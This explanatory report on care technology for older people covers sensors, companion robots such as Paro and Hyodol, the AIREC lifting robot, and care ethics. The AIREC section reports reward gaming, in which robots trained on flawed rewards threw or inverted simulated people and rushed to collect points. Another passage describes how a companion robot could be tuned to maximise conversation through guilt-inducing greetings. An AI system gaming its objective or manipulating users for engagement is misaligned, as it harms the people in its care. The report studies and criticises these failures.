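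A sensible home would keep visiting residents who need turning or changing, or who often wake up distressed, and use sensors to check on the others without disturbing them. Most homes already do something like this, keeping rounds for residents who need them.

A night round intrudes on residents' privacy only while staff are in the room, but a camera can record all night and store the footage. In MHLW's survey, 43.3 per cent of users had chosen devices with privacy in mind, such as ones that show only a silhouette. Only 14.1 per cent limited which staff could see the data, and only 9.0 per cent had set a time limit for keeping it.

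More than four-fifths of homes using the devices had explained them, either to all residents and families or to those directly affected, but 11.5 per cent had explained them to nobody. Of the homes that did explain, 96.7 per cent said that people had generally understood and agreed. This figure relies on managers' accounts and doesn't separate residents from their families, even though a daughter who lives an hour away may gladly accept a camera that her mother would hate.

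Some residents show that they object to a sensor by avoiding it. In one near-miss case, a resident nearly fell while trying to climb out of bed without touching the sensor mat, because they wanted to go to the toilet without the staff knowing. The Association for Technical Aids recommends that homes where this often happens consider a sensor that residents are less likely to notice, such as a camera or one under the mattress. Residents would then have no need to climb around a mat, but they would also lose their only way of refusing. Before changing the sensor, someone should ask why the resident wants to go alone. The resident may simply be embarrassed about needing help, and a carer waiting outside the door might be enough.

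## Does a robot that holds attention provide companionship?

Staff can check a bed sensor's alert by going to the room, but checking whether a companion robot is working is much harder. Care homes and local governments buy these robots to comfort people or make them less lonely. No instrument measures comfort directly, so researchers measure things that may accompany it. Some film residents and record how long they look at the robot or talk to it, which they call engagement. Others rate mood or agitation, track medication use, or give people a loneliness questionnaire. Some robots also log every touch and conversation.

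Engagement is only a proxy for wellbeing. A resident may stare at a moving robotic seal because it soothes her, because it puzzles her, or because nothing else in the room is moving. The most useful trials measured both engagement and wellbeing.

### Paro switched on and switched off

The best evidence on Paro, a robot seal, comes from *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a trial with 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. The researchers assigned whole homes at random so that residents in one group wouldn't come across another group's seals. Nine homes with 138 residents received Paro, ten with 140 residents received Paro with its robotic features disabled, and nine with 137 residents continued with usual care.

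Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant gave the resident the robot seal with a short scripted introduction, left, and collected it 15 minutes later. In earlier trials, someone had stayed to encourage the resident, so it was hard to tell whether the robot or the person caused the effect.

A resident who receives Paro also gets a visit, a break in the afternoon and something soft to hold. A comparison with usual care measures the combined effect of all of this. The switched-off seal had the same fur and weight and came with the same visit, so a difference in outcomes between the two seals shows what the movements and cries added.

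The table gives the results as effect sizes, which express the difference between two groups relative to how much residents' scores varied. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small, 0.6 as medium and 0.8 as large. The usual-care cells for looking at and talking to the seal are empty because those residents had no seal.

| Effect after ten weeks | Paro against switched-off seal | Paro against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
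|---|---|---|---|
| More looking at the seal | 0.61 | – | – |
| More talking | 0.29 | – | – |
| More signs of pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 | No clear difference |
| Less time with a neutral expression | No clear difference | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Less agitation on film | No clear difference | 0.12 | No clear difference |
| Less agitation in staff ratings | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

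The working robot was clearly better at holding attention. It also did slightly better than usual care on mood and agitation recorded on video, but the trial did not show that it did better than the switched-off seal on either. This doesn't prove that the two seals were equally good. The estimate for pleasure favoured the working robot, and a larger trial might have confirmed a small advantage.

Residents' pleasure also declined more than their attention. Between the first and tenth weeks, the Paro group's looking score fell by about a quarter, while its pleasure score fell by more than half. A manager who tracked only how long residents watched the seal would have missed most of the decline in pleasure. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Moyle and colleagues found little sign of lasting benefit.

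In the first and fifth weeks, the Paro group showed more anger than the usual-care group, and the films suggested that a few residents accounted for most of it. They became angry when Paro interrupted what they were doing, when other residents kept handling it, or when the assistant took it away. Anger at having Paro taken away may be a sign of attachment, which would count in the robot's favour on an engagement score.

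Staff ratings showed no benefit from either seal, but many staff did not complete the form, and the average changes cover only 209 residents. The films also measured agitation during the 15 minutes with the seal, while staff rated it over the previous two weeks. Paro may calm a resident while she holds it without making her less agitated during the rest of the week.

Paro is expensive for the short period of calm it provides. It sells online for £6,000 before tax (Ahlin and Mann, 2025, *Ambiguous animals, ambivalent carers and arbitrary care collectives*). Moyle and colleagues concluded that a home with limited money could use a soft toy instead, and that no home should use Paro to replace staff time.

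### What other trials add

*From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* summarises an analysis by Ong and colleagues, who pooled 14 studies of robots and lifelike dolls with 1,256 participants. They found less agitation, better mood, more social interaction and lower medication use, but no clear change in depression, anxiety or quality of life. The drop in medication use is potentially the most valuable result, because the drugs doctors prescribe for agitation have side effects. But it depends on a doctor noticing that a resident is calmer and changing the prescription.

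Reviewers disagree about who benefits most from Paro, the robotic seal. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a ten-week study in which residents with milder dementia and less agitation gained more from it. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* reports that Paro appeared to help people with advanced dementia more. A home can't yet use a diagnosis to predict who will like the seal, so somebody has to try it with each resident and watch how they respond.

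Several newer trials lack a comparison as good as the switched-off seal. In *Social robot PIO intervention for improving cognitive function and depression* (Lim and Oh, 2025), 33 South Korean day-centre users with mild to moderate dementia did a six-week programme with a robot called PIO, while 33 others had usual care. The average cognitive score rose from 18.1 to 21.9 in the robot group and stayed at 18.2 in the usual-care group. But the programme also gave the robot group ten hours of organised activity, and without a similar programme led by a person, nobody can tell how much PIO contributed.

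The pooled results for loneliness are less certain than the average effect suggests. *Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025) combined 19 studies with 1,083 participants and found an average reduction in loneliness of 0.59, on the same kind of scale as in the table. Only eight of the studies had a control group. Their average effect was larger, at 0.88, but the plausible range ran from almost no benefit to a very large one.

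Small studies with disappointing results also seemed to be missing. This could be because small trials in which the robot made no difference were never published. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest that disappointing results may hardly exist, since a robot is unlikely to make people much lonelier, but that would only explain the lack of studies that found harm.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025), one of the more careful trials, tested something other than a robot's company. The trial recruited 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone in or near Tokyo. Half of them had a small talking robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks. Loneliness fell by 3.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80 in the group with the robot, and by 0.6 points in the group without one. The 3.1-point difference was less than half of the 7 points that the researchers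 had considered meaningful when they planned the trial.

People, not software, wrote most of what the robot said in these conversations. Trained operators worked in shifts day and night, answering each voice message with a reply that the robot spoke aloud. Relatives could also send messages through the robot. The result is therefore better evidence that lonely people benefit from hearing from another person than that they benefit from a machine.

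### The person who hands over the seal

Moyle's team deliberately left residents alone with Paro, but in everyday use a worker decides who should have it, explains it and takes it away. Ahlin and Mann describe this in the dialysis unit of an Austrian hospital, where patients lay beside a blood-cleaning machine for about four hours every other day.

The unit's psychologist had seen a nursing home's Paro, a robotic seal, and wanted one so that patients could have some fun. The head of the unit said they did not have 4,000 euros, so the psychologist approached a drug company and suggested that the seal might make patients take their medicines more reliably. The company paid, and she named the seal Stella after the company. Stella therefore had a second purpose before any patient used it.

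The psychologist also asked the head nurse to offer Stella to patients. The nurse, who objected morally to an artificial animal that imitated feelings, made the offer as a joke. One man joked back that it was too cool for him.

Only one patient, whom Ahlin and Mann call Frau Hermann, became a regular user. She was 75, did not have dementia, lived alone and often saw nobody on the days between treatments. She brushed Stella's fur and said she had fallen in love with its eyes.

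Lending Frau Hermann the seal, Stella, made work for the nurses. They had to test a patient for resistant bacteria before each loan, wait for the result, disinfect the seal and lay an extra sheet under it. Some nurses thought Stella was good for her, while one told her she didn't need it. Other patients shook their heads. Within a week of that happy session, Frau Hermann said she was embarrassed and did not want the seal any more. A doctor later recalled that Frau Hermann's new partner had told her she wasn't a baby.

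A film of Frau Hermann brushing Stella would have scored very high for engagement. But nobody could have predicted from the film that she would give the seal up, because the reason involved the people around her.

Chevallier's study of Paro in French nursing homes, cited by Ahlin and Mann, found that staff were always involved when residents used the robot. Staff told people with dementia to stroke the seal and talk to it. Paro may work for many residents because of this encouragement, and in that case the Australian trial underestimated what a good carer can do with it. But the carer's time is then part of the treatment, so a fair test would compare Paro with a soft toy, a photograph album or a cup of tea, offered by the same carer for the same 15 minutes.

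Taking the robot away also requires judgement, as it did with Ito at Sakura. Some of the anger in Queensland came from people who had just had the robot seal taken away for the afternoon.

### Dolls for people who live alone

South Korean local governments now give talking dolls to older people who live alone. If a doll upsets one of them, there may be no one to notice, whereas a carer in a nursing home could see it. The makers' figures suggest wide use. Hyodol says about 14,500 of its dolls, which share the company's name, are in use in South Korea (*In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly*, The Star, 2026). A rival doll, Chorong, is in use in 124 local authorities (*'말벗 AI'에 의존하는 노인들*, 구예지, 2026). ElliQ, a lamp-like device in the United States, also combines conversation with safety monitoring.

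Hyodol is a soft doll that looks like a small child. It reminds people to eat and take their medicine, plays songs and quizzes, and responds to touch. Older versions played recorded lines, and newer ones can also hold a conversation using ChatGPT. Kim Ji-hee, who runs the company, wrote scripts for the doll after interviewing older people. She made the character depend on its user because many of them felt empty once nobody needed them. When someone comes home, the doll says, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day."

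University researchers have found that many people like Hyodol and a good number do not. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* (Lee, Yun and Park, 2024) describes a study that gave the robot to 41 older Korean immigrants in the United States. Six returned it within a week, mostly because they were too busy for it. After four months, another 11 returned it, although they could have kept it for free, and 24 kept it.

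Some who kept the doll treated it as a grandchild. One man carried it to the park in his backpack and sat it on a bench between himself and his wife, who said they argued less because it gave them something to talk through. Others felt guilty when they had no time to answer its requests to play.

The most common complaint among people who returned the doll after four months was its noise, which startled those who lived alone. Another was that it repeated itself. One woman said she had adored the doll until it kept using the same words, and "then I realize it's a robot".

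People who kept the doll spent an average of 13 hours a day alone, compared with 19 for those who gave it back, according to a table in Lee, Yun and Park's paper. The paper's text says the keepers spent more time alone, but the table doesn't support that, or the conclusion that the doll suits the most isolated people. The two groups differed more clearly in depression, which had been diagnosed in nine of the 24 keepers and none of the 11 who returned the doll.

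Depressive symptoms and medicine-taking improved across the whole group. But the study had no control group, and the researchers found no clear difference in improvement between people who kept the doll and people who didn't want it. Regular contact with the research team could explain some of the change. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* also covers a Hyodol study in which loneliness and depression scores fell for some users, but none of the reductions were statistically significant.

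Alerts are a separate benefit. Hyodol notifies relatives when its sensors detect an emergency, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025). South Korea recorded more than 3,920 "lonely deaths" in 2024, in which people died alone and weren't found for a long time, so even a crude alarm could matter. To judge the alarm, a local authority would have to count the emergencies it detected, those it missed and the false alarms, as a home should with a bed sensor. Because the alarm is part of a companion, someone who finds the companion annoying may switch both off. One of the Korean American users turned Hyodol off because it talked over the television.

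### When more conversation is the goal

The longest record of people talking to Hyodol shows why the number of conversations is a poor measure of success. *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026) analysed eight months of conversations between the robot and 12 regular users. Four were older adults, four were middle-aged men on low incomes and four had disabilities.

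At first people gave the doll orders, such as to sing or turn up the volume. After some months many greeted it, confided in it and asked how it was. The middle-aged men talked to it most, averaging about 2,090 exchanges each, compared with 880 for the older adults. Yet several of the men who talked to it a lot were as lonely as before or lonelier, while some of the older and disabled users became a little less lonely.

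Lee, Baek and Park suggest that the doll may have made the men more aware of what they lacked. Or men who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have turned to the doll more. With four men and no comparison group, the study can't separate these explanations. Under either one, a rising number of conversations would have looked like success while the user was getting worse.

Hyodol's goals come from Kim's scripts and from the local governments that distribute it, so this doesn't mean that its software tries to maximise conversation. But a company could easily tune a talking robot to do that, because the robot already logs every exchange, whereas measuring loneliness means asking people questions every few months. Engineers could try different greetings and keep whichever led to the most talk.

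Suppose a woman speaks to her robot doll 20 times a day. One version of its software suggests lunch at a community centre. She starts going three days a week and speaks to the doll only eight times on those days. Her weekly total falls from 140 exchanges to 104, so an engineer who sees only the log would remove the suggestion. A greeting that makes her feel guilty for going out might raise the total again.

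More frequent requests from the robot would also raise the count. *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot* notes that Hyodol, a robot doll, asks people to hold its hand after they take their medicine. This is a sensible way to confirm a reminder, but if the log counts that touch as affection, responses to the doll's requests can be mistaken for evidence of a close relationship.

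A company or local authority could instead track outings, visits and loneliness, and let people choose how often the doll speaks. But many of the Korean Americans rarely described themselves as lonely, even though they had little contact with their families, so even a very good companion could hardly have improved their loneliness scores.

### Is the comfort a deception?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that people can benefit significantly from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about what it is. Amanda and Noel Sharkey developed the point in 2012, saying in a passage that Ahlin and Mann quote that any benefit comes from "deceiving the elderly person" into thinking a relationship with the robot is possible. On this view, giving someone a robot can wrong her even if it makes her happy, because her happiness depends on a false belief.

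Robert and Linda Sparrow raised a more practical objection in 2006. They expected financial pressure to lead to robots replacing staff, leaving older people with less human contact and worse lives.

Many users know that their robot is a machine, which is the first reply to the charge of deception. Frau Hermann understood this perfectly well about Stella and loved its eyes anyway. In a Korea Herald report that Dawn carried, users of several companion robots called them "human" or "family", and none called them machines or dolls. It is hard to tell from this what they believed, since plenty of people call a dog family without mistaking it for a person.

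In the Australian trial, the motionless, silent seal held less attention than the working one, but the trial found no clear difference in residents' mood or agitation. This also counts against the idea that any comfort depends on lifelike behaviour. It suggests that part of the benefit comes from holding something soft, which requires no false belief. Deception is still possible, because a resident with severe dementia might take either seal for a living animal.

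Explaining on the first day that the seal is a robot isn't enough for someone who can't remember it. Staff can still avoid adding to the confusion by calling it a robot each time they bring it, and by not telling the person that it has missed them. Hyodol's greeting is harder to defend, because its author knew that a doll can't wait for anyone. The company could replace that line and keep the songs, the reminders and even a warm welcome.

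Some people say they prefer the doll. Bang Chun-ja, who is 78 and has little contact with her daughter, told AFP that people had hurt her and that with Hyodol "I never get hurt". Anyone who wanted to take the doll away to protect her dignity would need to offer her something better. Frau Hermann's case shows that disapproval does harm too. Concern about treating older people like babies is reasonable, but in her unit it deprived a clear-headed adult of something she enjoyed.

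Bang's preference is also somewhat worrying, because a doll that never disappoints her may make seeing people seem less worth the risk of disappointment. This depends partly on what other company is available. Another user, Kim Young-bun, told AFP that she had nobody to talk to all day before the doll came, so on most days her alternative to Hyodol was no conversation at all.

This is the best argument for the dolls, but it assumes the silence can't be changed. Relatives and local governments can change how much company an older person has, and a doll might give them a reason not to. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended Hyodol to Bang, had seen it ease depression but still feared that families would visit less if they felt a device was looking after their parents.

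There is little evidence on whether robots increase or reduce people's contact with others. In the BOCCO emo trial, Murayama and Takase found no clear change in how often people saw or spoke to friends and relatives, but the trial lasted four weeks, which is too short for a family to change its habits. A local authority that hands out dolls could count relatives' visits and welfare workers' calls for a year before and a year after, and compare the counts with those for people still on the waiting list.

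## What happens when lifting a person is written as a reward?

Engineers who train a robot to lift people have to write a formula that scores each attempt, so the robot has an objective in its software, at least during training, unlike the fixed-function machines in most care homes. Miller, Almheiri and colleagues published such a formula in *Into My Arms* (November 2026). They trained AIREC, a humanoid with two arms and a wheeled base, to move a person from a bed to a wheelchair. This is a laboratory result, not a deployed product, and the physical robot lifted a mannequin.

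In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn a higher score. The formula that calculates the score is called the reward function.

AIREC practised in a simulator that ran 2,048 copies of the scene at once, and got good results within about an hour. The simulated person was made of spheres and cylinders with 15 joints, stood 155 cm tall and weighed between 11 and 33 kg, far less than most adults. The wheelchair was near the bed in the easier task. The harder task moved it further away and put an obstacle in between.

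### A reward for reaching the wheelchair

For comparison, Miller and colleagues trained a version with a simpler reward that scored the robot mainly on bringing its hands close to the body and the body close to the wheelchair. They trained this version five times on each task, with different random starting values.

In the easier task, the robot typically threw the person, dropped them from one hand into the other, or lifted them by the head or a single thigh. In the harder task, only one training run in five succeeded. In the others, the robot carried the person upside down by the ankles (one run), threw them overhead and backwards (two runs), or flipped them through a full circle (one run).

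The learning program had worked as intended, but the reward was wrong. The formula rewarded any movement of the body towards the wheelchair, even if the body was flying through the air. Engineers call this reward misspecification, which means that unwanted behaviour can earn a high score. A human carer asked to "move her to the wheelchair" would know to keep her the right way up without being told.

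Miller and colleagues built this version by removing their own improvements, and nobody proposed using it on a person, so it can't show how often a carefully designed reward would fail. Anyone who watched the simulation could also easily spot the failures. Readers can't tell from an average score whether the robot held someone by the ankles, so the researchers also published videos of individual runs.

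### Paying the robot to hold on

The improved reward begins with points on the two bodies. The researchers marked eight on the robot, including its hands, forearms and chest, and five on the person, at the shoulders, thighs and waist. They then paired them up. For example, the robot's hands belong at the person's left shoulder and left thigh. The robot earns more as the distance d between paired points shrinks, according to the formula

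D = 1 − tanh(d/k)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so D is 1 when the points meet and close to 0 when they are far apart. The scale k sets how quickly the score falls with distance. If k is very small, a robot standing a metre away scores almost nothing whichever way it moves, and has no clue which way to go. If k is very large, it scores nearly full marks before it has done anything. (The paper's text gives these two effects the other way round, which doesn't match its formula.)

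Engineers usually find k by trial and error. Miller and colleagues instead chose the score r0 that the robot should get at a known starting distance δ, and solved the formula for k:

k = 2δ/ln((2 − r0)/r0)

They used r0 = 0.05. If the robot starts 1 metre away, the fraction inside the logarithm is 1.95/0.05, or 39. The natural logarithm of 39 is about 3.66, so k is 2/3.66, or about 0.55 metres. With that k, the first formula gives a score of 0.05 at 1 metre, as intended.

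This score brings the robot's arms to the person but doesn't stop it from throwing them afterwards. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward for transport by a second number, which they call a gate:

gate = 1/(1 + e^((d − d0)/k))

Here d is the longest distance from any of the robot's hands or forearms to its partner point on the person, so one arm drifting away is enough to close the gate. The threshold d0 is 30 cm, and k is a separate scale that sets how sharply the gate closes. In the table, k for the reaching score comes from the worked example, and k for the gate is an invented value of 5 cm.

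| Distance between paired points | Reaching score | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 50 cm | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 30 cm | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 cm | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reaching score rises gradually to guide the robot's approach, while the gate works more like a switch on the transport reward. A robot that carries the person with its arms 10 cm from their partner points keeps 98 per cent of that reward, while one that has thrown the person a metre away keeps almost none.

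The last addition is a suggested path for the person's body. A reward for getting closer to the wheelchair leads the robot to move in a straight line, even when an obstacle is in the way. Miller and colleagues drew a curve around the obstacle by hand and divided it into 100 points. The robot received a reward for bringing the body within 25 cm of each point in turn.

With all three additions, the robot carried the person in much the same way in every training run, on both tasks. In the easier task it learned to complete the whole suggested path, then began to leave it as it found other movements that still succeeded. The additions made up only about 5 to 10 per cent of the total score. Miller and colleagues count the freedom to leave the path as a strength, because the robot can find a better movement than the one they drew. But it means the path is not a safety limit, since training can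 move the robot away from it whenever another route scores higher.

### Two more loopholes

The rest of the reward covers placing the person precisely in the chair and returning the robot to its starting posture. The paper's appendix describes a loophole in each part.

At first, the robot earned points for good placement at every moment, so it rushed to the wheelchair to collect them for longer. An invented example shows why rushing earned more points. The robot acts 30 times a second, and an attempt at the easier task lasts 10 seconds. A robot that arrives after 4 seconds and places the person roughly scores 0.8 on each of the remaining 180 actions, for a total of 144 points. One that takes 7 seconds and scores 0.95 has only 90 actions left, so it collects about 86 points.

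The researchers changed the rule to reward only improvement since the previous moment. The rewards over an attempt then add up to the final score minus the starting score, however long the robot takes. If both robots start from zero, the careful one now gets the higher total, 0.95 to 0.8.

The robot also received points for returning to its starting posture, even if it pushed the person aside as it withdrew. The researchers fixed this by adding another gate, which gives those points only while the person stays in place.

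The formula improved because somebody recognised each unwanted movement and could describe it in terms of distance. Throwing and shoving are easy to recognise, but a hold that strains a stiff shoulder might look perfect in a simulation, where the simulated person can't report discomfort.

### The test with a mannequin

For the physical test, the researchers put a hospital bed and a standard wheelchair in a replica bedroom. The mannequin was 155 cm tall, weighed 15 kg and wore jeans and a jumper. To simplify the task, they loosely wrapped its wrists together and its knees together. AIREC lifted it from the bed, turned, lowered it into the wheelchair and let go, with no human help. It did this with the wheelchair in two positions. Miller and colleagues believe this was the first time a humanoid completed such a transfer without a carer's involvement.

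The robot replayed movements recorded in the simulator, at a third of the original speed. It did not use the learned program to react to events, so it had no objective to pursue during the test. The same recording sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and the paper doesn't give the number of each.

In the simulator, the wheelchair was fixed in place, so the robot learned to push hard against it while lowering the person. This would have tipped over a real wheelchair. The researchers made the simulated chair slightly larger than the real one, which kept the robot from touching the real chair. But AIREC's safety system still often stopped the robot while it was lowering the mannequin, when several joints were close to their limits.

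AIREC isn't strong enough to lift most adults. According to Miller and colleagues, holding a 50 kg person half a metre away requires about 375 newton metres of torque at each shoulder, but AIREC's motors are rated for 220. Their figure seems to assume that one arm takes the person's whole weight. If two arms shared it equally, each shoulder would need about 250, which still exceeds the rating. Stronger motors exist, so this problem is easier to solve than deciding how the robot should use the extra strength.

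### What the score leaves out

The complete reward deducts 1,000 points if the robot loses its balance, and an attempt ends if the robot drops the person, so it can't earn any more. These rules protect the person from a bad fall, but they don't prevent a painful lift. The reward has no term for how hard the robot presses on the person, how far it bends their joints or whether they want to be moved.

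Care researchers have tried to write down what a good transfer involves. For *Development of a new assessment scale for measuring interaction during staff-assisted transfer* (2015), Thunborg, von Heideken Wågert and colleagues filmed carers in Sweden moving people with dementia. They listed 93 possible things to look for and kept 17 after asking 15 physiotherapists which were relevant. Eight concern the resident, such as whether she takes part and whether her face, body or voice shows discomfort. The other nine concern the carer, who should give a clear instruction just before the move, wait for a response and stay in contact throughout.

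Advice on pain is more specific. *Implementation of observational pain management protocol to improve pain management*, a plan for a trial in dementia care, recommends warning residents before a movement that may hurt and waiting for their permission if they can give it. It also tells carers to support painful knees during a transfer and not to pull residents by the arms when moving them in bed.

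| What a good carer attends to | Does AIREC's reward include it? |
|---|---|
| The person ends up properly seated | Yes, using the shoulders, thighs and waist |
| The lifter keeps its balance | Yes |
| The hold is secure | Partly, through the distance to the robot's arms |
| The hold avoids places that hurt | Only through a general choice of where to hold a body |
| The head has support | No, none of the five points is on the head or neck |
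| The person understands and is ready | No |
| The person shows no discomfort | No |
| The person does what she can herself | No |

The last omission, the patient's own effort, changes the task. *Translational Acceleration, Rotational Speed, and Joint Angle of Patients*, a study of nurses' technique, describes a transfer in which patient and nurse hug each other, stand up and turn together. AIREC carries a patient who does nothing, which suits someone who can't stand but not someone who could still do part of the work.

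When a carer transfers a person, looking and talking take up a good part of the time. In *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver*, a carer wearing gaze-tracking glasses moved a resident with Resyone, a bed that becomes a wheelchair, and spent 60.4 seconds looking at her face or talking to her. A therapist who lifted a practice doll by hand spent 7.63 seconds doing so. The Resyone transfer took 245 seconds, including putting on the resident's socks and shoes, and the manual one took 21.4, so the share of time was 25 per cent with the machine and 36 per cent without it. The comparison involved only one carer and one doll, so it can't show which method is better. Still, even with a doll, the therapist looked at the face for nearly two seconds before each movement.

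AIREC's training may have taught it the wrong response to a person in distress. Miller and colleagues prepared it for spasms and tremors by pushing the simulated person's chest at random moments, with forces greater than the weight of most of the simulated bodies. The robot learned to wrap a hand over the person's shoulder and hold them closer. This is sensible during a spasm, when the person could otherwise fall. But a resident may also push because the robot is hurting her. A carer would try to find out why she was pushing, while a robot trained this way would probably tighten its grip regardless.

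### When people took the mannequin's place

An experiment with a related robot shows how much a mannequin test can miss. In *It Worked on a Mannequin, But Not on a Human*, Matsumura, Miyake and colleagues used a humanoid called Dry-AIREC to roll people from their backs onto their sides. Three of the researchers also worked on the AIREC study. The robot calculated its movements from the person's posture and a model of the body, and turned six mannequins of different sizes and weights.

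The researchers then tried the procedure on seven volunteers, aged from their 20s to their 60s. Some reported pain when the robot pushed the shoulder and knee at the same time, so the researchers dropped that version. Volunteers also complained when the robot moved the knee first. The robot's fingers caught on a shoulder as the hand slid underneath, and one person disliked having the shoulder pressed down while it turned.

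A count of completed turns would have shown none of this. Engineers had written the calculations that controlled the robot's movements, so reinforcement learning didn't cause the problem. Any method that measures success by the body's final position can miss pain during the turn. The volunteers could say what was wrong, but healthcare professionals who took part warned that patients who need frequent turning often have stiff joints or fragile skin, and that many people with advanced dementia couldn't explain where it hurt.

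### Putting comfort into the formula

Engineers have known for years how to include some of the missing terms. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator in which robots feed, dress or wash a person, or scratch an itch. Its reward subtracts points for moving fast, pressing with more than 10 newtons near the target, pressing elsewhere on the body and spilling food. Somebody still has to decide how large each penalty should be. If the penalty for spilling is too large compared with the one for pressing, the robot may learn to push the spoon firmly against the mouth.

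The simulated person in Assistive Gym can also move. Training the person and the robot together raised the robot's success rate by an average of 30.4 per cent. A person who leans towards the spoon, for example, makes feeding easier.

People also differ in how they want a robot to touch them. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2025; the project included AIREC's lead researcher, Elle Miller) gave simulated people preferred ranges for force and speed and a dislike of repeated poking. Satisfying these preferences accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the maximum reward at each moment. The robots did worse with simulated people whose combinations of preferences they had not encountered in training, though the gap was much smaller when the people in training resembled those in the test.

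These preference rewards give the robot the person's preferences as numbers. A real robot would have to learn them from the resident, and what she means by "gently" might change when her hip hurts. In *Feasibility of implementing an innovative manual handling risk assessment training program*, one care-home resident said staff needed "to be aware of my individual issues" to help properly. All five residents in that study said it would be worthwhile to spend more time helping them move, so a reward for speed could work against what they wanted.

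*Learning to Assist* (2026) instead bases half of a simulated carer's reward on the reward of the person it helps. Engineers wrote the recipient's reward too, and it includes terms for the height of the recipient's head and the turning forces at the joints. Although this approach sounds closer to what people mean by care, the carer is rewarded when the recipient's score rises, whether or not a real person would feel better.

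The same difficulty would arise if someone turned the Swedish scale into a reward. An engineer could reward the robot for asking "Are you ready?" and waiting three seconds. The robot might then learn to ask, wait three seconds and lift, whatever the answer. To reward it for respecting a refusal, the engineer would need examples of how people with dementia refuse, including those who only grip the side of the bed.

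### The case for a robot that lifts alone

Miller and colleagues argue that depending on carers is hard on residents too. A person who can't get out of bed without help has to wait until somebody is free. They quote Henry Evans, who could not speak or move his limbs after a stroke and who calls robots "the best hope for significant independence". They also think automating transfers would give carers more time for emotional connection.

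The argument about independence is strongest for someone like Evans, who can decide when to get up and tell a machine to stop. A robot that moves a confused resident on the home's timetable would make her less dependent on the carer, but the home would still decide when she moves. The system in the paper doesn't let the person choose the destination or call off the lift. Engineers could add both, and a stop command should work regardless of the reward.

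The researchers prefer learned control because people are unpredictable. Methods based on an exact model of the body can offer safety guarantees, but they work less well when the person moves in ways the model doesn't cover. Copying a human is also difficult. When an expert tried to lift the mannequin by steering AIREC with a puppet, the mannequin slipped faster than the expert could react. In simulation, a learned program coped with different weights and with heights from 115 to 180 cm. This advantage is still untested on the physical robot, which replayed a fixed movement. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that an ordinary neural network isn't guaranteed to avoid unsafe actions when conditions change slightly. They want future robots to have touch sensors over the whole body and limits on force before anyone tries this with people.

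Earlier Japanese robots had lifted real people with a carer's help. The research institute RIKEN (2009) announced RIBA, which had touch sensors along its arms and could carry a person from a bed to a wheelchair. It followed a movement that engineers had set in advance. According to Miller and colleagues, a carer took over important steps, such as lifting the legs, and made small adjustments for the person's height. The carer could also stop if the person winced.

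RIBA's successors show that a robot that can lift a person in a laboratory doesn't quickly become a product. RIKEN (2011) said its partner company aimed to sell robots like RIBA-II "in the near future", but the next model, ROBEAR, was still experimental in 2015. It weighed 140 kg and was 80 cm wide, while standard doorways in Japan are about 60 cm wide, according to *Humanoid Robot RHP Friends* (Benallegue, Lorthioir and colleagues, 2024).

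Benallegue and colleagues avoided this problem by having a much lighter humanoid push Hug, the lifting machine that Sakura had tried, instead of carrying the person itself. They demonstrated the system at a trade fair in 2023. The robot handled routine transfers, and a human operator could take control remotely when something unusual happened. This keeps a person involved without requiring one in the room, which could help at night. But the system still depends on someone watching through cameras to notice that help is needed, or on the patient calling out.

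According to 凤凰网, the AIREC project aims to have a robot that can change a nappy by 2030, a more intimate task than lifting. A formula could score whether the new nappy is in the right place and the skin is clean, but it would be much harder to score whether the robot closed the door first or stopped when the resident tried to cover herself.

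## Can care be written down as rules, duties or preferences?

AIREC's reward included the positions of a person's shoulders and thighs, but not whether the person wanted to move. Others have tried to write down more of what care involves. Japan's national programme did this for companies that make care robots, and philosophers and software engineers did it for robots that have so far run mostly in laboratories and simulations.

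### What care theorists mean by care

Care ethics is a branch of moral philosophy that starts from dependence and particular relationships instead of general rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* traces it mainly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings in the mid-1980s. In 1993 the political theorist Joan Tronto divided care into four phases: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work, and seeing how the person receiving care responds. Lachman (2012) uses these phases in *Applying the Ethics of Care to Your Nursing Practice* to help nurses think through a case.

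Suppose a carer notices that a resident has drunk nothing since breakfast, decides to deal with it and brings her tea. On a function list, the task would now be complete. For Tronto it isn't, because the resident may push the cup away, and the carer then has to find out whether the tea is too hot or whether the resident wanted water or company. Some philosophers deny that care must always get a response, but they can still accept that a response is good evidence of whether the care worked.

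The Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol studied people with diabetes and, in *The Logic of Care* (2008), described care as continual adjustment. A nurse and a patient might agree on a blood sugar target, find that it leaves him faint at work, and then change the dose, his working day or the target itself. A thermostat also adjusts, but it can't change the temperature it was set to reach.

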